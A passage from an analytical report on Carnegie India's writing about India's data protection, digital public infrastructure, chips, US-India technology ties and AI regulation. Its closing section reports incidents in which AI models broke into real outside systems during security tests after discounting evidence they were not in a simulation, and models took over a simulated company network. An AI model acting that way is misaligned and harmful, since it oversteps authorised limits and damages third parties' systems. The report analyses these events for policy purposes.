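The courts have taken up the advocates' objections. The Delhi High Court asked the government to respond to a petition against the Act's exemptions and blocking powers, according to LiveLaw's *The Structural Hole In India's Data Protection Law*. In October 2026 the Supreme Court issued notice on a request to suspend the provisions challenged before it and set a hearing for 17 November. Hindustan Times' *Data protection law challenge* (2026) reports that the judges stressed the need to balance privacy with press freedom.

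### Promoting digital public infrastructure

Burman mostly warned about what the state might do with data, but the centre's work on digital public infrastructure was more favourable to the state and closer to its diplomacy. Kapoor and Ray noted in *The sunrise of digital public infrastructure and India's G20 opportunity* that in September 2022 India's foreign ministry had named the subject as a priority for the country's G20 presidency. Carnegie India helped to explain an idea that the government had already put on the agenda and that other countries had yet to define.

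Two essays from May 2023 addressed how to define digital public infrastructure (DPI). Massally, Matthan and Chaudhuri (2023), in *What is the DPI Approach?*, set out to give "negotiators, diplomats, and technologists" the language for a definition. Mohanty and Sahu (2023) suggested that countries first agree on principles and then use them to work towards a definition. They cited Aadhaar, which covered over 99 percent of Indian adults, as an example of scale.

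G20 members agreed on a framework for digital public infrastructure that August. Chaudhuri recalled in *Decoding the G20 Consensus on Digital Public Infrastructure* (2023) that few had thought this possible seven months earlier. The next two G20 presidencies, Brazil and South Africa, kept the subject on the agenda, according to *Decoding DPI*, a monograph from the Indian Institute of Management Bangalore. The European Union and the United States each pledged to work with India on such infrastructure in other countries.

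The centre then turned to how other countries could build such systems. In *The Future of Digital Public Infrastructure*, Varma, Matthan, Chaudhuri and colleagues (2024) proposed a ready-made package that countries could adopt quickly and at scale, which they called "DPI as a packaged Solution". They contrasted this with the usual method, in which a government commissions a custom system. In the same month, Gupta and Rai (2024) examined the economic benefits in *The Economic Case for Digital Public Infrastructure*, drawing on discussions at the 2023 summit.

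Pramod Varma had been Aadhaar's chief architect, and his co-author C. V. Madhukar headed Co-Develop, a fund that supports digital public infrastructure. Their experience makes their technical advice more credible, but they were not neutral about whether other countries should follow India. Some of the centre's donors also had a stake in whether those countries did.

At the 2025 summit, speakers from abroad described mixed results. Noureddine Boutayeb of Morocco said his country had drawn on India's model, enrolled 22 million people in a digital identity system and used it to provide free medical cover to 11 million. A panel with speakers from Uganda, Nigeria, Malawi and the Dominican Republic reported systems that could not exchange data, too few skilled staff, uncertain funding and dependence on suppliers. A ready-made package might ease the skills shortage, but could increase dependence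 on suppliers if only a few can maintain it. Participants in a closed workshop proposed independent accreditation, standards that would let a country change supplier, and more sharing of both failures and successes.

### Exclusion and surveillance

The two main objections to India's model both concern Aadhaar. The first is that people lose benefits when the system fails to recognise them or when their records are not linked to it. The economists Karthik Muralidharan, Paul Niehaus and Sandip Sukhtankar tested this in a randomised trial involving subsidised food in the state of Jharkhand. They reported in 2020 that requiring biometric checks did not by itself reduce theft and waste, but did cut benefits by about 10 percent for people who had not previously registered an Aadhaar number. When the state later used the transaction records to decide how much grain to send to shops, losses fell sharply,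 but so did the amount that households received. An enrolment rate of 99 percent does not measure this problem, because it counts the people who have a number, not those who receive their food.

The second objection is surveillance. Burman's 2020 paper records complaints that companies were using a welfare system to sign up customers, that data on where people proved their identity breached their privacy, and that an identity number used everywhere would let the state watch everyone. The Supreme Court upheld Aadhaar in 2018 but restricted its use by private companies. Burman's later warning about combined databases applies to the infrastructure his colleagues were recommending abroad. India built its identity and payment systems years before it had a data protection law, and a country that adopts a similar package may do the same.

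The term itself is also disputed. *"Digital Public Infrastructure" at a Turning Point* (2025) uses the abbreviation DPI only for the Indian-influenced model and the full phrase for the wider field. It also calls for an open, democratic debate about what such systems are for. *Why Digital Public Infrastructures?* (2026) compares India's systems with Brazil's and with two European proposals called EuroStack. Brazil adapted the Indian concept to its own needs, which suggests a government can adopt the idea without copying India's design.

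### Semiconductors

A chip passes through three main stages: design, fabrication on silicon wafers, and assembly, testing and packaging. India has many design engineers, most of whom work for foreign companies, but for decades it had almost no commercial fabrication. Konark Bhandari considered where the country might fit into this production chain in *The Geopolitics of the Semiconductor Industry and India's Place in It* (2023).

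Government policy has targeted chip design, fabrication and assembly. In December 2021 India announced incentives worth Rs 76,000 crore for chip and display manufacturing, with support for design. In June 2023 it approved an assembly and test plant by the American company Micron, and in February 2024 a fabrication plant by Tata Electronics and Taiwan's Powerchip. The fabrication plant is meant to make older types of chip for products such as cars and appliances. India will still have to import the advanced processors used for AI, and its access to them depends on American export policy.

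### From iCET to TRUST

The United States and India announced the Initiative on Critical and Emerging Technology (iCET) in May 2022 and launched it in January 2023. Their national security advisers led it, and it covered AI, chips, telecommunications, space and defence. In February 2025 Narendra Modi and Donald Trump announced its successor, TRUST (Transforming the Relationship Utilizing Strategic Technology). They called on companies from both countries to produce a roadmap by the end of the year for building American AI infrastructure in India.

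Carnegie India took up that task two months later, in a Track 1.5 dialogue during the Global Technology Summit. Officials from both countries met executives, lawyers, researchers and civil-society representatives to discuss how to finance, power and connect data centres. Carnegie India (2025) published three main recommendations.

The first concerned the AI Diffusion Rule, which the Biden administration had issued in January 2025. The rule divided countries into three groups and limited how many advanced AI chips the middle group, including India, could buy. Participants wanted Washington to revise the limits and simplify the paperwork while keeping the rule's core security aims. They also asked for reliable power, through a better grid, alternative energy sources and trusted equipment suppliers. They wanted the two governments to promote American open-weight models, which anyone can download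 and run, and to keep them free of export controls.

This programme could give Indian companies chips and models, and American companies customers. But most of the infrastructure would be American, so India would remain exposed to policy changes in Washington. Participants in a separate discussion at the summit took the Chinese company DeepSeek as proof that a developer with limited resources could build competitive AI. They urged India to expand its own computing capacity and back promising start-ups for the long term.

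On 13 May 2025, the US Commerce Department announced that it was rescinding the Diffusion Rule, which was more than participants in the dialogue had asked for. Companies would have had to start complying two days later, so the limits on India never took effect. American chipmakers and several governments had also opposed the rule, and no public evidence links the decision to the meeting in New Delhi. Older controls on chip exports, aimed mainly at China, remained.

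TRUST has lasted longer than the rule, but its results are harder to identify. Relations worsened in August 2025, when the United States raised tariffs on many Indian goods to 50 percent. Carnegie India was still following the initiative in October 2026, but that is weak evidence of how much the two governments were doing.

The summit's second Track 1.5 dialogue covered the active ingredients of medicines, another subject of the February agreement. Modi and Trump had spoken of expanding Indian manufacturing capacity, including in the United States. Participants advised against duplicating Indian factories there and preferred to build on plants in India that already met American standards. They also favored encouraging investment by forecasting demand and promising purchases in advance. In December 2025 Parliament replaced the nuclear liability law, which participants in the summit's closed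 nuclear session had wanted to amend.

### Europe, space and cyber security

Speakers at the 2025 summit thought India and the European Union could cooperate on clean technology, biotechnology and defence through their trade and technology council. One suggested a European counterpart to TRUST. A panel thought India and the EU could support limits on anti-satellite weapons tests, but found that the two did not yet see the same threats. Indian start-ups that track satellites and debris already work with government and military agencies, and the panel wanted international arrangements to use these start-ups too.

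At a closed meeting on cyber security, cyber ambassadors, officials and companies discussed how international law applies to attacks on power grids, data centres and undersea cables. They urged India to consider a dedicated military cyber command.

Anirudh Suri, a technology investor who has been a nonresident scholar at the centre, treats such questions as parts of one contest in his book *The Great Tech Game* (2022). He argues that technology now determines which countries become rich and powerful, as agriculture, trade and industry did in earlier periods.

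## Writing on AI regulation, safety and compute, 2024 to 2026

Carnegie India's writing on AI regulation grew out of its December 2023 summit. The following February, Amlan Mohanty and Shatakratu Sahu of the technology programme published *India's AI Strategy*, an essay that drew on the summit's discussions. Mohanty and Sahu (2024) expected India's emphasis on innovation and welfare to appeal to developing countries that did not want rich countries' worries about "existential risk" to hold them back.

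They were more critical of India's domestic record. The government had responded to deepfakes (realistic fake images and recordings of real people) with ad hoc advisories and legal threats, but they saw no coherent strategy. They wanted it to classify AI risks and settle who is liable when an AI system causes harm. The following month, the government issued an advisory telling companies to obtain its permission before deploying certain AI models in India. It withdrew the advisory after sharp criticism and issued another.

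### Seventeen interviews

Mohanty and Sahu (2024) returned to the subject that November in *India's Advance on AI Regulation*, drawing on interviews with seventeen senior officials, executives, lawyers, technologists and scholars, and on several months of public and closed discussions. They promised anonymity, and some interviewees were frank. One official blamed the March advisory on another agency rather than the Ministry of Electronics and Information Technology (MeitY), which leads on technology regulation. Another thought MeitY was "not doing enough" about AI's risks. But the paper does not specify how many interviewees came from each group, so its claims about what officials or academics generally think are hard to check.

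Mohanty and Sahu found broad agreement across government, industry and civil society that India did not yet need a comprehensive AI law, that existing laws could deal with many risks, and that companies should regulate themselves for now, with extra rules for some high-risk uses. The groups disagreed about whether AI's risks are new, how far existing law reaches, and whether self-regulation is enough. No industry interviewee supported a separate AI law, but one of two camps among the lawyers did, so the agreement was less complete than Mohanty and Sahu's summary suggests. Academics wanted regulators to intervene where AI could do irreversible harm, and one activist wanted immediate action on the government's own use of AI.

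The authors matched harms to statutes to show what existing law covers. A person who circulates a deepfake, for example, may be guilty of cheating by impersonation under the Information Technology Act and the criminal code. For biased hiring software, they listed four laws, which deal with disability, transgender people, wages, and crimes against disadvantaged castes and tribes. None of the four covers religion, which leaves a gap. An interviewee described another gap, in which a hospital collects health data for a diagnosis and the data is later used to train an AI model without the patient's knowledge.

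Their roadmap began with studies of how each sector uses AI, a classification of risks based on evidence of harm, and a search for gaps in the law. They wanted companies to regulate themselves for at least six to twelve months. They advised against co-regulation, in which the government endorses or helps to write industry standards, because India had not yet made it work in fields such as online gaming. But they also wanted the government to have new legal powers to create rights and duties quickly if evidence of market failure appeared.

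### The government's guidelines

On 5 November 2025 the government published its own framework, MeitY's *India AI Governance Guidelines*, which has no legal force. It follows the paper closely in most respects.

| | Mohanty and Sahu, 2024 | Government guidelines, 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Separate AI law | Not for now | Not at this stage |
| Voluntary measures | For at least six to twelve months | No end date, but some may become mandatory |
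| Main risks | Malicious use, discrimination, transparency failures, systemic risks, loss of control | The same five, plus national security |
| Evidence of harm | Market studies and reports by government agencies | A national database of AI incidents |
| New rights | Consider compensation for misuse of AI and a right to object to automated decisions | Possible if existing rules fail, for example a right to move one's data |
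| Coordination | Prime Minister's Office or National Security Council Secretariat | A new AI Governance Group under the Principal Scientific Adviser |
| Enforcement | Sector regulators, plus a stronger MeitY or a new regulator | Sector regulators and ministries |

Mohanty and Sahu had combined light-touch regulation at first with the legal means to act quickly later. The drafting committee also favoured light-touch regulation. The main difference is that it left new laws on emerging risks for the long term.

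Two of the committee's eleven members had written for Carnegie India. One was Mohanty, although the Press Information Bureau's *MeitY Unveils India AI Governance Guidelines under IndiaAI Mission* (2025) lists his affiliation as NITI Aayog, the government's policy think tank. The other was Rahul Matthan, a lawyer who had co-written two of the centre's papers on digital public infrastructure.

The guidelines cite four Carnegie India publications, including Mohanty and Sahu's paper. An annex on existing law repeats all six harms that the paper had matched to statutes, in almost identical wording, and adds a seventh on securities trading. Both documents also misname the Protection of Children from Sexual Offences Act, writing "Prevention" instead of "Protection". The committee evidently used the paper's text, so the guidelines are not independent support for its conclusions.

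Tech Observer reports that MeitY's top official will chair the expert committee that the guidelines proposed, and that three industry bodies will have seats on it.

### An Indian safety institute

Britain announced the first AI safety institute after hosting a summit on the risks of advanced AI at Bletchley Park in November 2023. In *Disrupting AI Safety Institutes* (2024), Rudra Chaudhuri, then Carnegie India's director, found opinion in India split over whether the country should have one. Supporters thought that an Indian institute could supply technical skills the government lacked and give developing countries a say in global norms. Sceptics in industry and government feared another regulatory bureaucracy, or suspected that India was considering the idea only because the West wanted it to.

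He proposed an Indian institute that would not even need to be called an AI safety institute. The British institute was a directorate inside the government, and the American one concentrated on standards. India's could be based at a leading technology university or an incubator for social projects. Technologists from Kenya and Nauru would work there with Germans and Americans on farming, water and health, using cheap compute and open-source models adapted to local data. Ministries would continue to make the rules.

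Chaudhuri called these "loose thoughts", and they leave out the main purpose of a safety institute, which is to test advanced models for dangerous abilities. This was the most distinctive work of the British and American institutes, and he did not explain who would do it in India. Those institutes had no power to make binding rules either, so fear of a new regulator was a weak reason to reject their model. Two months later, Mohanty and Sahu recommended a more conventional institute for research, testing, training and international cooperation.

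India announced its institute in January 2025. The guidelines describe a hub-and-spoke network that tests AI systems, drafts standards, advises policymakers and represents India abroad, while other agencies enforce the law. The network structure and lack of regulatory power resemble Chaudhuri's idea, but the tasks are closer to those Mohanty and Sahu proposed. The committee asked the government to give the institute adequate resources.

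### Compute, data and talent

In March 2024, the Indian government approved the IndiaAI Mission, a five-year programme with a budget of about Rs 10,372 crore (US$1.3 billion). In *The Missing Pieces in India's AI Puzzle*, Suri (2025) argued that in practice the mission had concentrated on chips and Indian-language models and neglected talent, data and research. Infrastructure received about Rs 4,500 crore and start-ups Rs 2,000 crore. Three research centres shared Rs 990 crore, or roughly $7 million a year each.

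Suri found that nearly all of India's top AI researchers went abroad in 2019, but almost 20 percent stayed in 2022. India ranked fourth in the world by number of AI publications between 2010 and 2019, but fifteenth by citations. Foreign platforms held most of the data that Indians produce online, and Sarvam, a well-funded Indian start-up, had resorted to training its models on synthetic data.

He recommended four to six well-funded research centres with globally competitive salaries, a chief data officer for the government, and several data marketplaces instead of one state platform. He also wanted to open up payment, health and other records under privacy rules. Opening them this way depends on a working Data Protection Board, which India still lacked in mid-November 2026.

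The government has kept buying chips. Suri reported plans for just over 18,000 graphics processing units (GPUs), the chips most used for AI. By August 2025 the mission offered more than 38,000 at subsidised rates, and the target for the end of 2026 is 100,000. The mission also chose four start-ups to build Indian foundation models, which are large general-purpose models that others can adapt, and covers up to a quarter of their compute costs.

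Konark Bhandari focused more on India's bargaining power than on the number of chips. In an essay in the April 2026 collection *For People, Planet, and Progress* (Singh, Bharadwaj and colleagues, 2026), he advised India to look for bottlenecks in AI hardware supply. He suggested packaging and testing central processing units, the general-purpose chips that data centres increasingly need to run AI models. This is easier than making advanced GPUs and would suit India's new assembly plants, but it would give India little leverage as long as customers can get the same service in Malaysia or Taiwan.

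In *Build, Not Buy*, published on 31 July, Bhandari (2026) then urged India to ask what the world needs rather than what applications it can build on other countries' infrastructure. In early November, this was still the newest AI article the centre was promoting on its website.

In the collection by Singh and colleagues, Adarsh Ranjan examined data centres' use of electricity and water. He expected their share of India's electricity use to rise from under 1 percent to about 3 percent by 2030. Most data centres are in cities that already lack water. Yet India has no national policy on building and running them, and its environmental rules do not explicitly require an impact assessment. Ranjan's case for binding conditions is strong, but his water figures are inconsistent. At his rate of 25.5 million litres per megawatt a year, India's 1.5 gigawatts of capacity would use about 38 billion litres,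 not the 150 billion he gives for 2025.

### Military AI

The centre has published less on military AI. *India's Normative Stance on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (Bharadwaj and Bhatt, 2024) summarised the position India had taken in international forums. In December 2023 India was one of four countries to vote against a UN General Assembly resolution on such weapons.

A month after that essay, Carnegie India published *Charting the Global Dialogue on Military AI* (2024), a summary of the main points of a discussion it had held. The summary records a warning that there was little time to regulate before current military practice became the norm, and support for forums such as REAIM, a series of summits on the responsible use of military AI.

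India did not endorse the outcome of the September 2024 REAIM summit in Seoul. *AI in Warfare*, published by the Indian military think tank CENJOWS, calls this a "wait and watch" approach. India also declined to sign the next summit's declaration, shortly before it hosted the AI Impact Summit. Only 35 of 85 countries signed, down from about 60 at the previous summit, according to Strive Edge IAS's *Military AI And Urgency Of Guardrails*.

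### The AI Impact Summit

India hosted the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi in February 2026, after earlier AI summits at Bletchley Park, in Seoul and in Paris. Carnegie India prepared for it with a closed session in April 2025 and the Innovation Dialogue that December. It was a "knowledge partner" to the summit's working group on economic growth and social good, and ran a side event with the Observer Research Foundation, according to Brookings' *Takeaways from the India AI Impact Summit*. The centre's researchers were therefore assessing a summit their employer had helped prepare, and a footnote in the April collection discloses the partnership.

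Nidhi Singh's opening essay is the most enthusiastic. More than ninety countries and organisations endorsed the summit's declaration, including the United States, China, Russia and the United Kingdom. She took this as proof that a country from the Global South could set the terms of a major technology negotiation. But the terms were voluntary, which made them easier to accept, and the American statement at the summit strongly opposed any global governance of AI.

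Tejas Bharadwaj counted references to "AI safety" in the four summit declarations: 15 at Bletchley Park, 14 in Seoul, six in Paris and none in New Delhi, where the declaration used "secure and trusted AI". This is a crude measure, but company promises changed in the same direction. In Seoul, 16 companies signed commitments on the safety of advanced AI. In New Delhi, 13 promised to publish aggregated data on how people use their systems and to improve how they test those systems in neglected languages. Bharadwaj suggested that Switzerland, the next host, open talks on an international body, modelled on the physics laboratory CERN, to audit models for countries and start-ups that cannot afford to do so.

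Other researchers wrote about what developing countries might gain from AI. Shruti Mittal and Singh described the Global AI Impact Commons, a repository of AI projects with evidence of benefit. One entry is Adalat AI, which is used in Indian courtrooms and is being tested in African countries with a similar legal tradition. Carnegie India contributed to the repository, but Mittal and Singh warned that it could become an unreliable archive without steady funding, and they wanted it to include failures. Charukeshi Bhatt argued that adding more languages to training data is not enough if the text comes mostly from official documents, because native speakers may find the output alien. She proposed local language centres that pay speakers to record everyday usage.

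Critics doubted that the summit had involved the people it was meant to help. BehanBox's *We Need to Remove the Halo Around AI* (2026), an interview with two researchers from the non-profit IT for Change, complained that evidence, specifics and "communities themselves" were missing. Bhandari's *India Signs the Pax Silica* (2026) noted that on the summit's last day India also signed Pax Silica, an American-led declaration focused on semiconductors. India was moving closer to the United States on chips while presenting itself as a voice for developing countries.

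### Adoption or binding rules

At the December 2025 Innovation Dialogue, Chaudhuri argued for putting adoption first. He said that discussions in the United States and China were often about superintelligence, AI that far surpasses human abilities, but that India cared about "AI's real-world impact today" on farmers, patients and students. According to the news agency ANI, he gave the example of 16 million farmers who receive AI advice on crops in 19 or 20 languages. ANI's headline contrasted his position with "fear-driven regulation", which was the agency's summary rather than a quotation from him.

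Delay also does harm if it keeps useful advice from a farmer or a diagnosis from a patient, and Mohanty and Sahu cite researchers from developing countries who treat missing out on AI as a risk in itself. Many of their interviewees doubted that the Indian state had the expertise or investigative powers to enforce a new law. In *AI is getting cheaper faster than any other transformative technology* (September 2026), the research group Epoch AI estimated that the cost of reaching a given benchmark score falls about thirteenfold a year, so India can benefit from capable models without building the most advanced ones.

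Supporters of binding rules can reply that weak enforcement undermines existing laws too. Both the 2024 paper and the government's guidelines cite the data protection Act of 2023 as applying when a company trains AI on personal data without consent, but most of the Act's duties for businesses have not yet taken effect. One of Mohanty and Sahu's interviewees also thought that self-regulation does little to separate good companies from bad ones.

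The case for adoption is weaker on severe risks. Mohanty and Sahu wanted evidence of harm before the government adopted new rules, and saw no pressing need to regulate existential risks. Waiting for evidence is reasonable for biased lending, where regulators can study past decisions and compensate people, but it is a poor rule for rare disasters because there may be no evidence of harm until one happens.

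Events in 2026 strengthened this objection by showing that loss of control and AI-run cyberattacks are no longer distant possibilities. In *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, published in September, Anthropic examined four cases in which its models broke into real outside systems during security tests. The models had been told they were in a simulation, and they discounted evidence that they were not. In December the UK AI Security Institute, formerly the AI Safety Institute, reported in *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* that two OpenAI models had taken over its hardest simulated company network in every completed run. The newer model's median cost was $168. Real attacks would be harder, because the network had no active defenders, the models' safeguards were off, and a setup error gave them extra access.

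These incidents weaken the idea that a country can concentrate on adoption and leave severe risks to the countries that build the models, because an attacker can use a foreign model against an Indian bank or power grid. They do not show that India needs a comprehensive AI Act, and an Indian law would not have prevented them. The best response is probably to require testing and supervision of AI in critical systems and give the safety institute enough money to check the results, which is narrower than either side's position. The guidelines already recommend such testing and human oversight but do not require them. The powers that Mohanty and Sahu proposed in 2024 would have let the government make them compulsory quickly.
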